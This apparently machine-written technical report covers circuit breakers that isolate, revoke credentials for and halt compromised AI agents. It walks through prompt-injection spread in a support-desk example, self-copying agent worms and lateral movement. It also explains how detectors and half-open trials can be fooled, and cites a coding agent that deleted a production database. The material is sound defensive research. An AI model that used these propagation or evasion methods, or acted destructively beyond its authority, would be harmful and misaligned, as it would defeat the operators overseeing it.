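# Circuit breakers for compromised components in AI agent systems: isolation, credential revocation and halting

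## What is a circuit breaker in an agent system?

A circuit breaker in an AI agent system is a mechanism that automatically cuts off a component that appears to be acting for an attacker or outside its authority. The name comes from electrical wiring by way of software engineering. A circuit breaker limits how far the damage spreads after something has gone wrong, while preventing the attack is a separate task.

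In this report, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent usually connects to tool servers, which are services that offer tools or data. These connections often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. The agent also holds credentials, the keys or tokens that prove its identity to other services. Many agents store notes that they or other agents read in later sessions. An attacker who controls one part of the system may be able to reach the others through any of these connections.

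### A support desk with four agents

A company's support desk, for example, might run on four agents and two tool servers. An orchestrating agent assigns work to three workers: a reading agent that opens and summarises incoming tickets, an account agent that looks up customers and issues refunds, and a reply agent that writes back. The records server holds the customer accounts and carries out refunds, and the mail server receives tickets and sends replies. All four agents read and write one shared memory, which holds notes on customers and past cases. Each agent has its own credential, which grants only the access that agent needs, so the reading agent can fetch tickets but cannot issue a refund.

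Now a ticket arrives with instructions hidden in its text, and the reading agent follows them. The agent is now compromised, meaning that it acts for an attacker or outside its authority. Stolen access, poisoned data or the agent's own conduct, without any attacker, can have the same result. In its next summary, the reading agent reports that the customer has passed an identity check and wants a refund to a new card. The orchestrator forwards the request and the account agent pays the refund. These two are infected agents, because the compromised agent misled them and they passed the harm on, though nobody attacked them directly.

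The blast radius of a compromised component is everything it can read, change or misdirect before something stops it. The reading agent's credential covers only some tickets and the shared memory, but its blast radius is much larger because it can also misdirect refunds. Permissions are also a poor guide to harm because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent might do there.

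Lateral movement is using access to one component to gain access to another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. The assistant hands a task to an orchestrating agent with fewer rights, and the token leaks along with the task. An attacker who sends the orchestrating agent a crafted request can then delete a private repository. The same kind of leak would occur at the support desk if the account agent left its credential in a shared note and the reading agent picked it up.

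A component is any part that operators can cut off by itself: an agent, a tool server, a credential, or a memory partition (a separately controlled part of the stored information). The support desk has one undivided memory, so its operators can cut off all of it or none. This is a fairly common design weakness, since a breaker can only isolate parts that the builders made separable.

### The software pattern behind the name

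Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) made the circuit breaker a familiar part of software design. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Nygard with popularising the pattern, and Brooker (2022) doubts that the book was its actual origin. (The name also belongs to an unrelated method that trains a model's internal representations against harmful output.)

The circuit breaker pattern is meant to stop one slow service from bringing down several healthy ones. When a program calls a service on another machine and the service hangs, the program waits. If many callers are waiting, they run out of the resources they need for other work and fail as well.

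The remedy is to wrap the call in a small piece of code that counts failures. In Fowler's example each timeout adds one to the count and each success sets it back to zero. Write *f* for the count, *k* for the threshold (five in the example), *t* for the time since the last failure and *T* for a waiting period. The breaker is then always in one of three states:

- **Closed**, when *f* < *k*. Calls go through as normal.
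- **Open**, when *f* ≥ *k* and *t* ≤ *T*. Every call returns an error at once, and the breaker does not contact the service.
- **Half-open**, when *f* ≥ *k* and *t* > *T*. The next call goes through as a trial. If it succeeds the breaker closes, and if it fails the wait begins again.

The terms "closed" and "open" come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. Tripping the breaker switches it from closed to open, which stops the flow.

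Real circuit breakers are more elaborate. Fowler suggests tripping on a failure rate, such as 50% of calls, or setting different thresholds for different errors. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a half-open breaker closes only after a set number of consecutive successes, and a single failure reopens it.

This ordinary breaker is also useful in agent systems. In *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, the developer Velida describes a chat agent for personal health data whose tool calls pass through a standard breaker, which by default opens when 10% of calls fail within a 30-second window. The purpose is largely to save money, because when a tool fails and the agent tries again, it sends the full conversation back to the language model, and the developer pays for every token. This is a sensible way to handle faults, but it does little against an attacker.

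Brooker also objects more generally that circuit breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. Engineers design modern distributed systems to keep serving some clients when they cannot serve all of them. Clients also know too little about the inner workings of the systems they call. The same problem arises in security. If an attacker has corrupted one tool on the records server, cutting off the whole server also stops every honest refund. Sometimes that is justified, because nobody can tell which of the server's other tools are still safe. Still, the objection is a good argument for making components small, so that cutting one off stops less legitimate work.

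### Why a hostile component needs a different breaker

Fowler's breaker, placed between the orchestrator and the compromised reading agent, would probably never trip. It is designed to detect unreliable components, and the compromised agent still answers promptly and in the right format. There are no timeouts to count, and every successful call resets the counter to zero.

The same difficulty arises when an agent does harm with tools it has permission to use. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes systems that are "working as designed" while taking steps that a human would be unlikely to approve. Sotiropoulos gives an example in which a tool accepts the command to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them, then sends the summary and the affected data outside through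 its permitted email tool. Every one of those calls can succeed. An error count can still help, since a clumsy attacker may run into a string of refused requests. But a security breaker has to respond to what the component does, because a breaker that relies on errors alone will miss competent attackers and will also cut off uncompromised servers that happen to be overloaded.

A circuit breaker used for security must also run outside the component it cuts off, and it must act on all of that component's channels, in both directions. The original breaker runs inside the caller's own program and protects the caller from a failing service. If the caller is compromised, an attacker who controls the program may be able to bypass the breaker or switch it off. Separate callers also have separate breakers, so the account agent's breaker could open against the records server while any other agent with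 access went on calling it.

Fowler mentions that the breakers in a building wait for someone to reset them, while a software breaker can save people the trouble by testing the service itself. Manual reset is safer for a component that may be hostile, with the breaker staying open until someone outside the component has evidence that the cause is gone. A timer makes sense for an overloaded server, which may well recover once callers leave it alone, but waiting does not remove planted instructions from a shared note or make a stolen credential safe again. The half-open trial is worse still, because a hostile component only has to behave well during the test. Requiring ten good answers instead of one makes the attack only slightly harder, if at all.

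### Isolate, revoke, halt

A security breaker can take three actions. Isolation cuts a component's channels to the rest of the system. Revocation makes a credential unusable before it expires. Halting stops the component's work, including any queued tasks. The table shows each action applied alone to the compromised reading agent.

| Action | What the breaker does | What this stops | What remains possible |
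|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Severs the agent's channels to the orchestrator, the mail server and the shared memory | New messages, tool calls and memory writes by the agent | An attacker who has copied the credential uses it from another machine |
| Revoke | Makes the agent's credential unusable | Calls that depend on the credential, including calls by someone holding a copy | The agent goes on sending false summaries over any channel that does not check the credential |
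| Halt | Ends the agent's current run and cancels its waiting tasks | Any further step by the agent itself | A copied credential still works, and a restart may load the same poisoned notes |

The health-data agent in Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* has a kill switch that revokes its access without halting it. The switch disables the agent's identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity management service. According to Velida, the agent's next tool call then fails because its token no longer passes the check. The agent's container, the user interface and the data services deliberately stay up. This may be enough for an agent that can only read data, but perhaps not for one that can send messages to other agents. The switch could form part of a circuit breaker, but it lacks an automatic trip because someone has to notice the problem and run a command.

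Velida notes that the agent has its own identity, separate from the host application's, which matters for all three actions. If they had shared an identity, disabling it would have shut down the application along with the agent. The support desk follows the same principle by giving each of its four agents a separate credential. If they shared one, revoking it would stop the other three agents along with the compromised one.

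Isolation needs the most careful definition, because researchers also use the word for a permanent property of a system. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it for standing separation at five boundaries, by which they also sort the literature: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. In a circuit breaker, isolation is the act of closing such boundaries after suspicion has arisen. The five boundaries are still a useful checklist. If a breaker blocks the reading agent's tool calls but not its messages to the orchestrator, those messages still lead to the false refund.

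The containment time runs from the first harmful act until the component can do no more harm. If a breaker starts all three actions at once, the containment time is the delay before the breaker trips plus the time the slowest necessary action takes. Suppose the breaker isolates and halts the reading agent within seconds but cannot revoke its token. An attacker with a copy of the token can keep using it until it expires, and Velida gives one hour as a typical lifetime for such tokens.

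Even if isolation, credential revocation and halting all work perfectly, they affect only the component that the breaker trips on. The orchestrator still holds the false summary. As Jing and colleagues observe, in systems with several agents, other agents can forward a message, summarise it and store it in shared memory, so the harm may already have spread beyond the component when the breaker trips.

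### Where OWASP places the mechanism

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community that publishes free security guidance, and many security programmes use its Top 10 lists as a baseline. In December, OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for agentic applications, with contributions from more than 100 experts. OWASP numbers the risks ASI01 to ASI10, after its Agentic Security Initiative. Circuit breakers are relevant mainly to two of them.

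ASI08 is the category for cascading failures. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes false signals that cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact. Sotiropoulos defines the category more fully as a single fault or malicious event that propagates across interlinked agents. Snyk's training lesson *Cascading Failures* likewise focuses on impact beyond the original breach. At the support desk, the hidden instructions in the ticket would belong under ASI01, agent goal hijack, and the chain of misled agents that ends in a refund would belong under ASI08.

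ASI10 covers rogue agents, which are compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals and act as insider threats. It also covers agents that go wrong without an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the example of a coding agent at the company Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database.

The countermeasures under ASI10 come closest to isolation, credential revocation and halting. OWASP's guidelines, as Velida quotes them, recommend "kill-switches and credential revocation to instantly disable rogue agents", and quarantine in a sandbox so that investigators can examine the agent. Velida also quotes the guidelines under ASI08, which recommend segmenting the network, issuing short-lived credentials that cover a single task, and having operators "throttle or pause on anomalies".

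The term "circuit breaker" is more prominent among vendors. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists circuit breakers "between planner and executor" among the containment measures for cascading failures, and the security company Aikido includes them in its summary of the same entry. PointGuard AI sells circuit breakers for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the term. Sotiropoulos uses "blast-radius controls" to mean throttles, rate limits and the segmentation of agents. Those measures slow or confine a compromised agent, whereas a breaker cuts it off.

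Sources also differ on which OWASP risks a circuit breaker addresses. Microsoft's account of the OWASP list connects the ability to disable or restrict an agent with ASI08 (cascading failures) and ASI07 (insecure communication between agents). For ASI10 (rogue agents), it gives a different control, which prevents agents from changing their own logic. The classification matters somewhat in practice, because someone who sees a breaker as a defence against cascades will look for harm passing between agents before tripping it, while someone worried about rogue agents will watch each agent's own behaviour. The support desk needs both kinds of monitoring, because the reading agent's false summary looks like ordinary traffic until the account agent acts on it.

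A circuit breaker can also cause damage when it trips on a false alarm. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI08 with a set of defence agents. One of them mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, the others accept the alert as authoritative, and their automated playbooks shut down services and isolate networks. Nobody had compromised the affected components, and the shutdowns caused all of the damage.

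## How does damage spread from one compromised component, and how fast?

By the time a breaker trips on the support desk's reading agent, the orchestrator may already have the false summary. The harm depends on where that summary can go next and how quickly the breaker acts.

### Five routes out

The most obvious way for damage to spread is through messages between agents. A compromised agent can send false facts (such as the claim about the identity check that never happened) or instructions that the receiving agent follows as if its own operator had written them. Isolation stops this by blocking the compromised agent's outgoing messages.

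Shared memory carries the same kind of content with a delay. A note that the reading agent writes today can mislead the account agent next week. Isolating the reading agent stops new notes but leaves the old ones in place, so the breaker must also isolate the memory partition. Giving every agent a private memory does not fully prevent the spread. In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack spread between personal assistants that had no shared memory and could not message each other. One assistant stored instructions from a poisoned file in its own memory and later wrote them into a new document. Its user passed the document to a colleague, whose assistant read it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a similar loop through files that agents save and later reread.

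A credential gives its authority to anyone who holds or copies it. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that attackers can steal and replay bearer tokens, which are credentials that work for whoever presents them. Only revocation cuts off this access, and some services keep accepting a revoked credential for a while.

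When damage spreads through delegated authority, the compromised agent asks a more privileged agent to do something, and that agent does it with its own rights, without sharing its credential. Budzyn and colleagues give the example of a user-facing agent that misinterprets a harmless request and delegates an unsafe action to an agent with more access. At the support desk, revoking the reading agent's credential would not stop the false refund, because the account agent pays it using its own valid credential. The breaker has to halt the delegated task, wherever it is waiting, and block further requests.

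Operators are probably most likely to overlook shared infrastructure as a route for damage to spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 deployments of agent-evaluation software for connections between runs that should be separate. The default settings of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, put two separate containers (isolated environments for running programs) on the same network. The researchers placed three freshly generated markers in one container and read all three from the other. The same kind of attempt failed on Harbor, an evaluation tool that gives each project its own network. The researchers supplied the address and used no language model, so the test shows that a path exists but not that an agent would find it. A breaker that controls only the agent's messages and tool calls would leave this path open, so isolation has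 to cover the network as well.

### Blast radius as reachability

How far a compromise can travel depends on how these routes connect, which a directed graph makes easy to work out. Draw an arrow from component *u* to component *v* if a compromised *u* could read, change or misdirect *v*. The blast radius of *u* is then every component that can be reached by following arrows:

*B*(*u*) = { *v* ≠ *u* : a path of arrows leads from *u* to *v* }

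*INFA-Guard* (2026) also treats a system of agents as a directed graph, but with arrows only for messages between agents. A blast radius needs arrows for memory and tool servers too. For the support desk, leaving out credentials and any hidden network paths, the arrows are:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Reading agent, account agent, reply agent, shared memory |
| Reading agent | Orchestrator, shared memory, mail server |
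| Account agent | Orchestrator, shared memory, records server |
| Reply agent | Orchestrator, shared memory, mail server |
| Shared memory | All four agents |
| Mail server | Reading agent |
| Records server | Account agent |

An attack that starts at the reading agent, a worker with few permissions, can reach the orchestrator, the shared memory and the mail server in one arrow, the account agent and the reply agent in two, and the records server in three. The reading agent's blast radius is therefore all six of the other components. The orchestrator is much more central, but its blast radius is also all six of the others. However, it is only two arrows from the records server, while the reading agent is three. Each extra arrow usually means another agent that the attack has to mislead and another point at which a breaker could stop it.

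Removing only the arrow from the reading agent to the orchestrator leaves the blast radius at six, because a planted note still reaches every agent through the shared memory. Removing only the arrow from the reading agent to the memory also leaves it at six, because the reading agent can still send messages to the orchestrator. Removing both arrows reduces it to one, the mail server.

However, removing a single arrow can sometimes make a large difference. The records server has only one incoming arrow, from the account agent. Removing it takes the customer accounts out of the blast radius of every other component. This also stops legitimate refunds, so an operator might reserve that cut for cases where nobody yet knows which agent is compromised.

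Reachability gives an upper bound because it counts harm as certain to cross every arrow, including arrows that only allow reading. Definitions based on permissions give smaller answers. Some of the work surveyed in *SoK* (2025) counts the resources that a component can access in a graph of permissions, which for the reading agent would be just the mail server and the shared memory. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that a sub-agent's blast radius never exceeds its parent's when each delegation narrows the permissions. This guarantee is useful against lateral movement, but the definition of blast radius includes only resources within the sub-agent's own scope and remaining budget, so it excludes the harm from a false report that misdirects the parent.

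### The race between spread and isolation

The graph leaves out time. Suppose a compromised component makes *c* contacts an hour, each contact compromises the receiver with probability *p*, and the breaker isolates every compromised component after *D* hours. Then each one compromises, on average,

*R* = *cpD*

others. Take *c* = 12 and *p* = 0.1. If *D* is half an hour, *R* is 0.6, so the first component compromises 0.6 others on average, those compromise 0.36 more, and so on. The expected total, counting the first component, is

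1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) = 2.5

If *D* is two hours, *R* is 2.4, so each generation is 2.4 times as large as the one before. The third generation has about 14 members, and the total grows without limit.

The threshold is *R* = 1, which in this example means isolation after 50 minutes. The expected total rises steeply as *D* approaches that point. At 45 minutes, *R* is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 components, four times the total at 30 minutes. A breaker that isolates components only just before the threshold is therefore a poor design target.

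*D* has to apply to every infected agent as well as the component the attacker took over. If the breaker monitors only the reading agent, nothing limits how long the orchestrator can keep forwarding false requests.

Lowering *p* also leaves more time for isolation. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four architectural defences reduced the success rate of injected instructions in a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%, across 14 types of attack. If *p* equalled those rates and there were 12 contacts an hour, the time available would grow from about 16 minutes to about two hours.

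### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes a system large enough that the attack never runs out of new components. The support desk has only four agents, so growth there would stop almost immediately, and the reachable set is a better guide than *R* for a system that small. The formula also assumes that contacts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when all the agents run on the same model, because a message that misleads one will probably mislead the next.

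Some agents also have far more contacts than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* includes simulations of 30 assistants whose users exchange files over up to 60 time steps. Assistants infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this average, *R*, fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. However, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation. If real systems are similar, quickly isolating the few most widely read agents may matter more than shortening the average response time.

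A file or a memory partition can also outlast the agent that wrote to it. In one of these simulations, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. Isolating the agent that wrote it after *D* hours would have left the document in circulation. *Share-Borne AI Virus* notes that resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak either, because the next infected file can reinfect the assistant.

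A single value of *R* can mislead in another way when a system contains different kinds of agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through an example with two classes, networked agents and more isolated ones. The values are invented for illustration:

| One compromised agent of this class | Networked agents it compromises | Isolated agents it compromises |
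|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The growth factor for the whole system is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, 1.092, so early spread sustains itself. The number within each class is below 1, but networked agents compromise isolated ones, which compromise networked ones in turn. A team that studied either class alone would therefore wrongly expect an attack to die out. In Matsuoka's version with message isolation, quarantined imports, protected state and faster removal, the factor falls to 0.381. Estimates of *R* should include the traffic between groups, even if each group looks safe.

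### Prompt infection

Early evidence on spread through messages comes from *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), which tested instructions that tell each agent to copy them into its output. The first experiment used short chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now well out of date. The first agent read a poisoned email, PDF or web page, and the attack counted as a success if the harm reached the end of the chain. Showing agents only part of the message history, rather than all of it, lowered the self-copying attack's success rate by about 20% but did not stop the spread.

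The second experiment simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. Infecting every agent took an average of 4.7 turns in the smallest town, which had 10 agents, and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. Growth was logistic, fast at first and then slower as fewer clean agents remained.

That speed depended on how the agents recalled memories, which was partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. The infectious text included a request for the highest score, and without that request the infection died out after about three turns. The results are therefore weak evidence for how fast an attack would spread in a system that selects memories differently.

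### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in an isolated testbed. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for personal agents that can meet in shared chat channels. In the attack, an agent writes hostile instructions into its own configuration file, carries them out when it next starts a session, and passes them to other agents during ordinary conversation. A trial counted as a success only if all three steps happened.

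Zhang and colleagues tested the attack through three routes (a web page, an add-on package and a direct message), with three harmful tasks and five language models. They ran 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. It succeeded most often through add-on packages, at 82%.

In separate tests of chains up to five hops long, attacks using packages travelled 4.8 hops on average, while attacks using direct messages travelled 3.0. The direct messages weakened because the models reworded them at each hop. Rewording offers little protection against attacks that use a link or a package, because every agent receives the link or package in its original form.

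These success rates are far above the *p* = 0.1 in the worked example. Wu and colleagues also found high rates when they gave agents a half-finished unsafe task and told them to continue. Four models carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. With 12 contacts an hour and *p* = 0.63, the breaker would have to isolate each infected agent within about eight minutes. The breaker probably has longer than that, because an AgentWorm trial allowed up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each, which is much more than one contact. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where channels carry other traffic and people may notice odd requests.

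Zhang and colleagues estimate *R* at 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5, from an assumed five contacts per cycle of interaction and the measured success rate of 0.84. Here *R* counts the new infections each infected agent causes in one cycle, so a breaker would need to act within about a quarter of a cycle to bring it below 1. They also projected that among 40,000 agents, between 37% and 58% would remain infected even if operators cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle. In their model, however, each cleaned agent returns to service and can be infected again. The projection is therefore good evidence against cleaning and restarting agents while the attack is still circulating, but weaker evidence about a breaker that keeps them isolated.

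In tests of OpenClaw's built-in controls, restricting which commands an agent could run reduced the attack's overall success rate to zero, because the harmful tasks no longer ran. But the malicious instructions still entered the configuration file in 75% of trials and spread to other agents in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. A circuit breaker that blocked only harmful commands would therefore leave agents that look harmless but keep infecting others.

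Sandboxing broke the loop completely by confining all tool use, including file writing, to a temporary container whose changes disappeared at the end of the session. The instructions never reached the real configuration file, so none remained to run or spread after a restart. Sandboxing is a permanent safeguard rather than a breaker, but the result suggests that a breaker should also cut off an agent's access to its own saved configuration. The test covered only attacks that depend on that file. An attack that spreads within a single session, as in Lee and Tiwari's chains, would not need it.

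## What evidence should trip the breaker?

An attack that spreads within minutes leaves no time for an investigation, so operators have to decide in advance which evidence is enough to cut a component off. Some events are so rare in a healthy system that a single one justifies an automatic trip. Most other evidence is a statistical departure from a component's usual behaviour, which could mean an attack or just a heavy workload. Such a departure normally justifies only a warning, unless it is extreme or a separate signal supports it.

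### Near-certain signals

A decoy credential is a fake key that operators plant where an attacker is likely to look. At the support desk, they could leave a token for the records server in the shared memory. The token gives no access and no task needs it, but the records server raises an alarm whenever somebody presents it. An uncompromised agent might conceivably try the token after its own credential fails, but it would also be acting outside its authority, so the breaker should trip anyway. If operators plant a different decoy in each location, the one presented also shows where the attacker has been reading.

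An unapproved change to a tool server is almost as clear a signal. Tool servers send a written description of each tool to the agent's language model, so an attacker who edits a description can plant instructions there. Operators detect changes by storing a cryptographic hash of the approved code and descriptions (a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does) and comparing it at every connection. A mismatch may only mean that the developers released an update without warning, but tripping the breaker is still reasonable because nobody has checked the new version. When another company runs the server, the operators can hash the descriptions they receive but cannot see the code, so they would miss a code change that left the descriptions the same.

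Calls to forbidden destinations need a narrower rule. If the reading agent requests an unfamiliar website, it may be following a link in a customer's ticket, so blocking and logging the request is enough. An automatic trip makes sense for destinations that no legitimate task could require, such as an internet address known to be malicious or the refund function on the records server, which only the account agent should use. Blocking the call is not enough in those cases, since an attacker who controls the agent can try another route.

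These signals produce few false alarms but miss many attacks. The false refund at the support desk triggers none of them, because every agent uses its own credential, calls unchanged tools and contacts only permitted destinations.

### A baseline for each agent

Catching an attack like that requires some idea of what each agent normally does. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends giving every agent its own baseline, a record of its usual behaviour. The document belongs to the Agentic AI Lens, a set of guidelines from Amazon's cloud business. It starts from general categories, such as the rate of calls, the volume of data read and the error rate, and then suggests different measures for different agents:

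| Agent | Suggested measures | What a sudden rise might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Outgoing emails, retrievals across customers | The agent is collecting customer data or sending it out |
| Coding | Commits, commands executed | The agent is planting code or exploring the machine |
| Data analysis | Queries, joins across tables | The agent is assembling data that its task does not need |

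If operators instead set one limit of 100 record lookups an hour for every agent, a data agent that normally makes 400 would trip the breaker constantly, while a support agent that normally makes 10 could copy another 90 customers' records every hour without setting off an alarm. AWS warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections.

Even a well-chosen measure helps only if the attack changes it noticeably. The false refund adds one ticket, one summary and one payment to the day's totals, which is well within normal variation. A more specific measure, such as the number of refunds to cards added the same day, would be more likely to reveal it.

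AWS also suggests scoring the quality of an agent's work, for example whether it picks the expected tools, and treating a sudden drop as an early warning. Above a set severity, it recommends automatic containment, because a compromised agent may keep operating for hours before someone responds manually. This is a fair reason not to rely on warnings alone. However, AWS gives no measured false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how far an agent's behavior should depart from normal before the breaker trips.

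### Calculating the threshold

Suppose an agent's tool calls over six hours were 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 50. A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean. Here the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is about 14.3, so the threshold is about 61. The 50 passes because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation used to set the threshold. Among *n* values, none can lie more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so with ten or fewer values the rule can never flag anything, even an hour with 5,000 calls.

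The median is much harder to distort. A robust threshold combines it with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

threshold = median + *k* × 1.4826 × MAD

The number *k* sets the sensitivity. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. For the six hours above:

1. The median is 12.
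2. The distances from 12 are 2, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 38, so the MAD is 1.
3. With *k* = 3, the threshold is 12 + 3 × 1.4826 × 1 ≈ 16.4.

The 50 is now far above the threshold, and the other five values are below it.

In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this formula to screen messages before agents receive them. Detection was steady for *k* between 2 and 4, with more false alarms below that range and more missed attacks above it. When they used an ordinary bell-curve threshold instead, the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks caught, fell only from 98.7% to 97.9%. The gap was probably small because they set the thresholds on clean runs, which contain few outliers. The robust formula matters more when the baseline may already include an attack.

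If an agent makes no refunds in most hours, the median and the MAD are both zero, so a single refund crosses the threshold. A fixed limit works better for rare actions like this. False alarms add up across measures. Even with normally distributed data, *k* = 3 would flag a healthy agent about once every 740 hours on each hourly measure. With 20 measures, that becomes a false alarm about every day and a half. This rate is tolerable for warnings but probably not for automatic trips, which should need a much higher *k* or agreement between separate measures.

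### Detectors that read agents' messages

Counting calls does not help when a compromised agent does harm through what it writes. Several research teams have therefore built detectors that treat the agents as a graph linked by messages and look for agents whose messages seem out of place. These detectors first turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

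In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labelled. The network combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours and of the messages between them. After every round, it gives each agent a probability of being an attacker. It transferred fairly well to other language models, with accuracy above 75% in most tests. However, operators seldom have many labelled attacks from their own systems, though such examples are easy to produce in a simulation.

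BlindGuard, which Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *BlindGuard*, does not need labels. It trains on normal conversations and creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to some of the agents' vectors. From these it learns to place normal agents close together and distorted ones far away. In use, it scores an agent by how little it resembles the others:

*s*(*i*) = −(1/*N*) Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

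Here *N* is the number of agents, *z*ᵢ is the learned vector for agent *i*, and sim measures how similar two vectors are. A higher score means a more suspicious agent.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which also trains only on normal conversations. XG-Guard averages all the agents' vectors to represent the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each agent is from that theme, both in its whole response and word by word. The word scores help operators see why it flagged an agent. In one case it highlighted "find the personal details", but it sometimes highlights punctuation instead.

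Researchers usually report the accuracy of these detectors as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows results for poisoned memory when the detector had not trained on that kind of attack.

| Detector | Training data | AUC on unseen memory attacks |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Conversations with labelled attackers (prompt injection only) | 60–64% |
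| BlindGuard | Normal conversations | 73–79% |
| XG-Guard | Normal conversations | 91–96% |

G-Safeguard reached 94–96% on the same attacks when its training data included them, so most of its accuracy came from training on those attacks. XG-Guard scored from 87% to 99.6% across six attack settings, although Pan and colleagues state that it always exceeded 90%.

These figures are of limited use for a breaker, which needs a threshold score at which to trip. A high AUC shows only that compromised agents tend to rank higher than uncompromised ones. In the BlindGuard tests, Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents and had the detector flag the three with the highest scores. The XG-Guard tests also flagged the top three. In a healthy system, this rule would cut off three uncompromised agents every time.

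BlindGuard and XG-Guard also assume that most agents are healthy. Once most are infected, the healthy agents become the outliers. Differences between roles may cause problems too. In many of the tests, every agent discussed the same quiz question, whereas the account agent and the reply agent at the support desk normally write quite different things.

A detector may also fail on a system unlike the one it was trained on. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that examine an agent's record of tool calls. Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on a second, with AUCs of 47–52%. One of the same designs reached 99.6% when trained and tested on the second benchmark. They did not test the three graph detectors, so their results are only a reason for caution about those.

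One monitor in the same tests did work on the second benchmark, with an AUC of 93%, and it needed no training on either benchmark. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. But most of its alerts would be false if only 2% of sessions contained a successful attack.

Scores like these are therefore better for choosing which agents to investigate than for tripping the breaker. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way. A lightweight detector flags suspicious agents based on their responses. A more thorough inspection then follows the connections between agents and examines the messages, memory and tool outputs that each one received. The system waits for this inspection before deciding whether an agent's state is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. A breaker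 could issue a warning after the first step and trip after the second, provided the inspection is quick enough.

### Signals visible only across agents

Sometimes a system behaves abnormally as a whole even though every agent in it looks normal on its own. In a pilot with six agents, Shi and colleagues attacked one agent through a tool and compared the result with a normal run. No single agent's state differed by more than 3%, but the combined state of the system differed by 51.8%. The size of that gap depends on how they combined the agents' states, so the result is better evidence that system-level signals exist than of how strong they usually are.

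*INFA-Guard* uses a more specific clue: an infected agent probably has an attacker or another infected agent among its neighbours. It gives each agent separate scores for being an attacker and for being infected. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, the detector either withdraws the finding or reclassifies a neighbour. At the support desk, signs of infection in the account agent would be a reason to examine the orchestrator, and then the reading agent.

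Many graph-based detectors rely on agents taking turns in fixed rounds, but real agents often work whenever a task arrives. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the F1 score of graph-based detectors fell from 72% with fixed rounds to 38% without them. Their detector, AcMAS, scored 94% with fixed rounds and 93% without. It reads the language model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it writes, and compares them with an average from normal runs. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies using a commercial model over the internet generally don't have.

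A much simpler check across components would catch the false refund. The reading agent's summary mentions an identity check, so the breaker can look for a matching entry on the records server and hold the refund if it finds none. This requires only a rule that certain claims must match a record, with no statistics.

### Slow attacks

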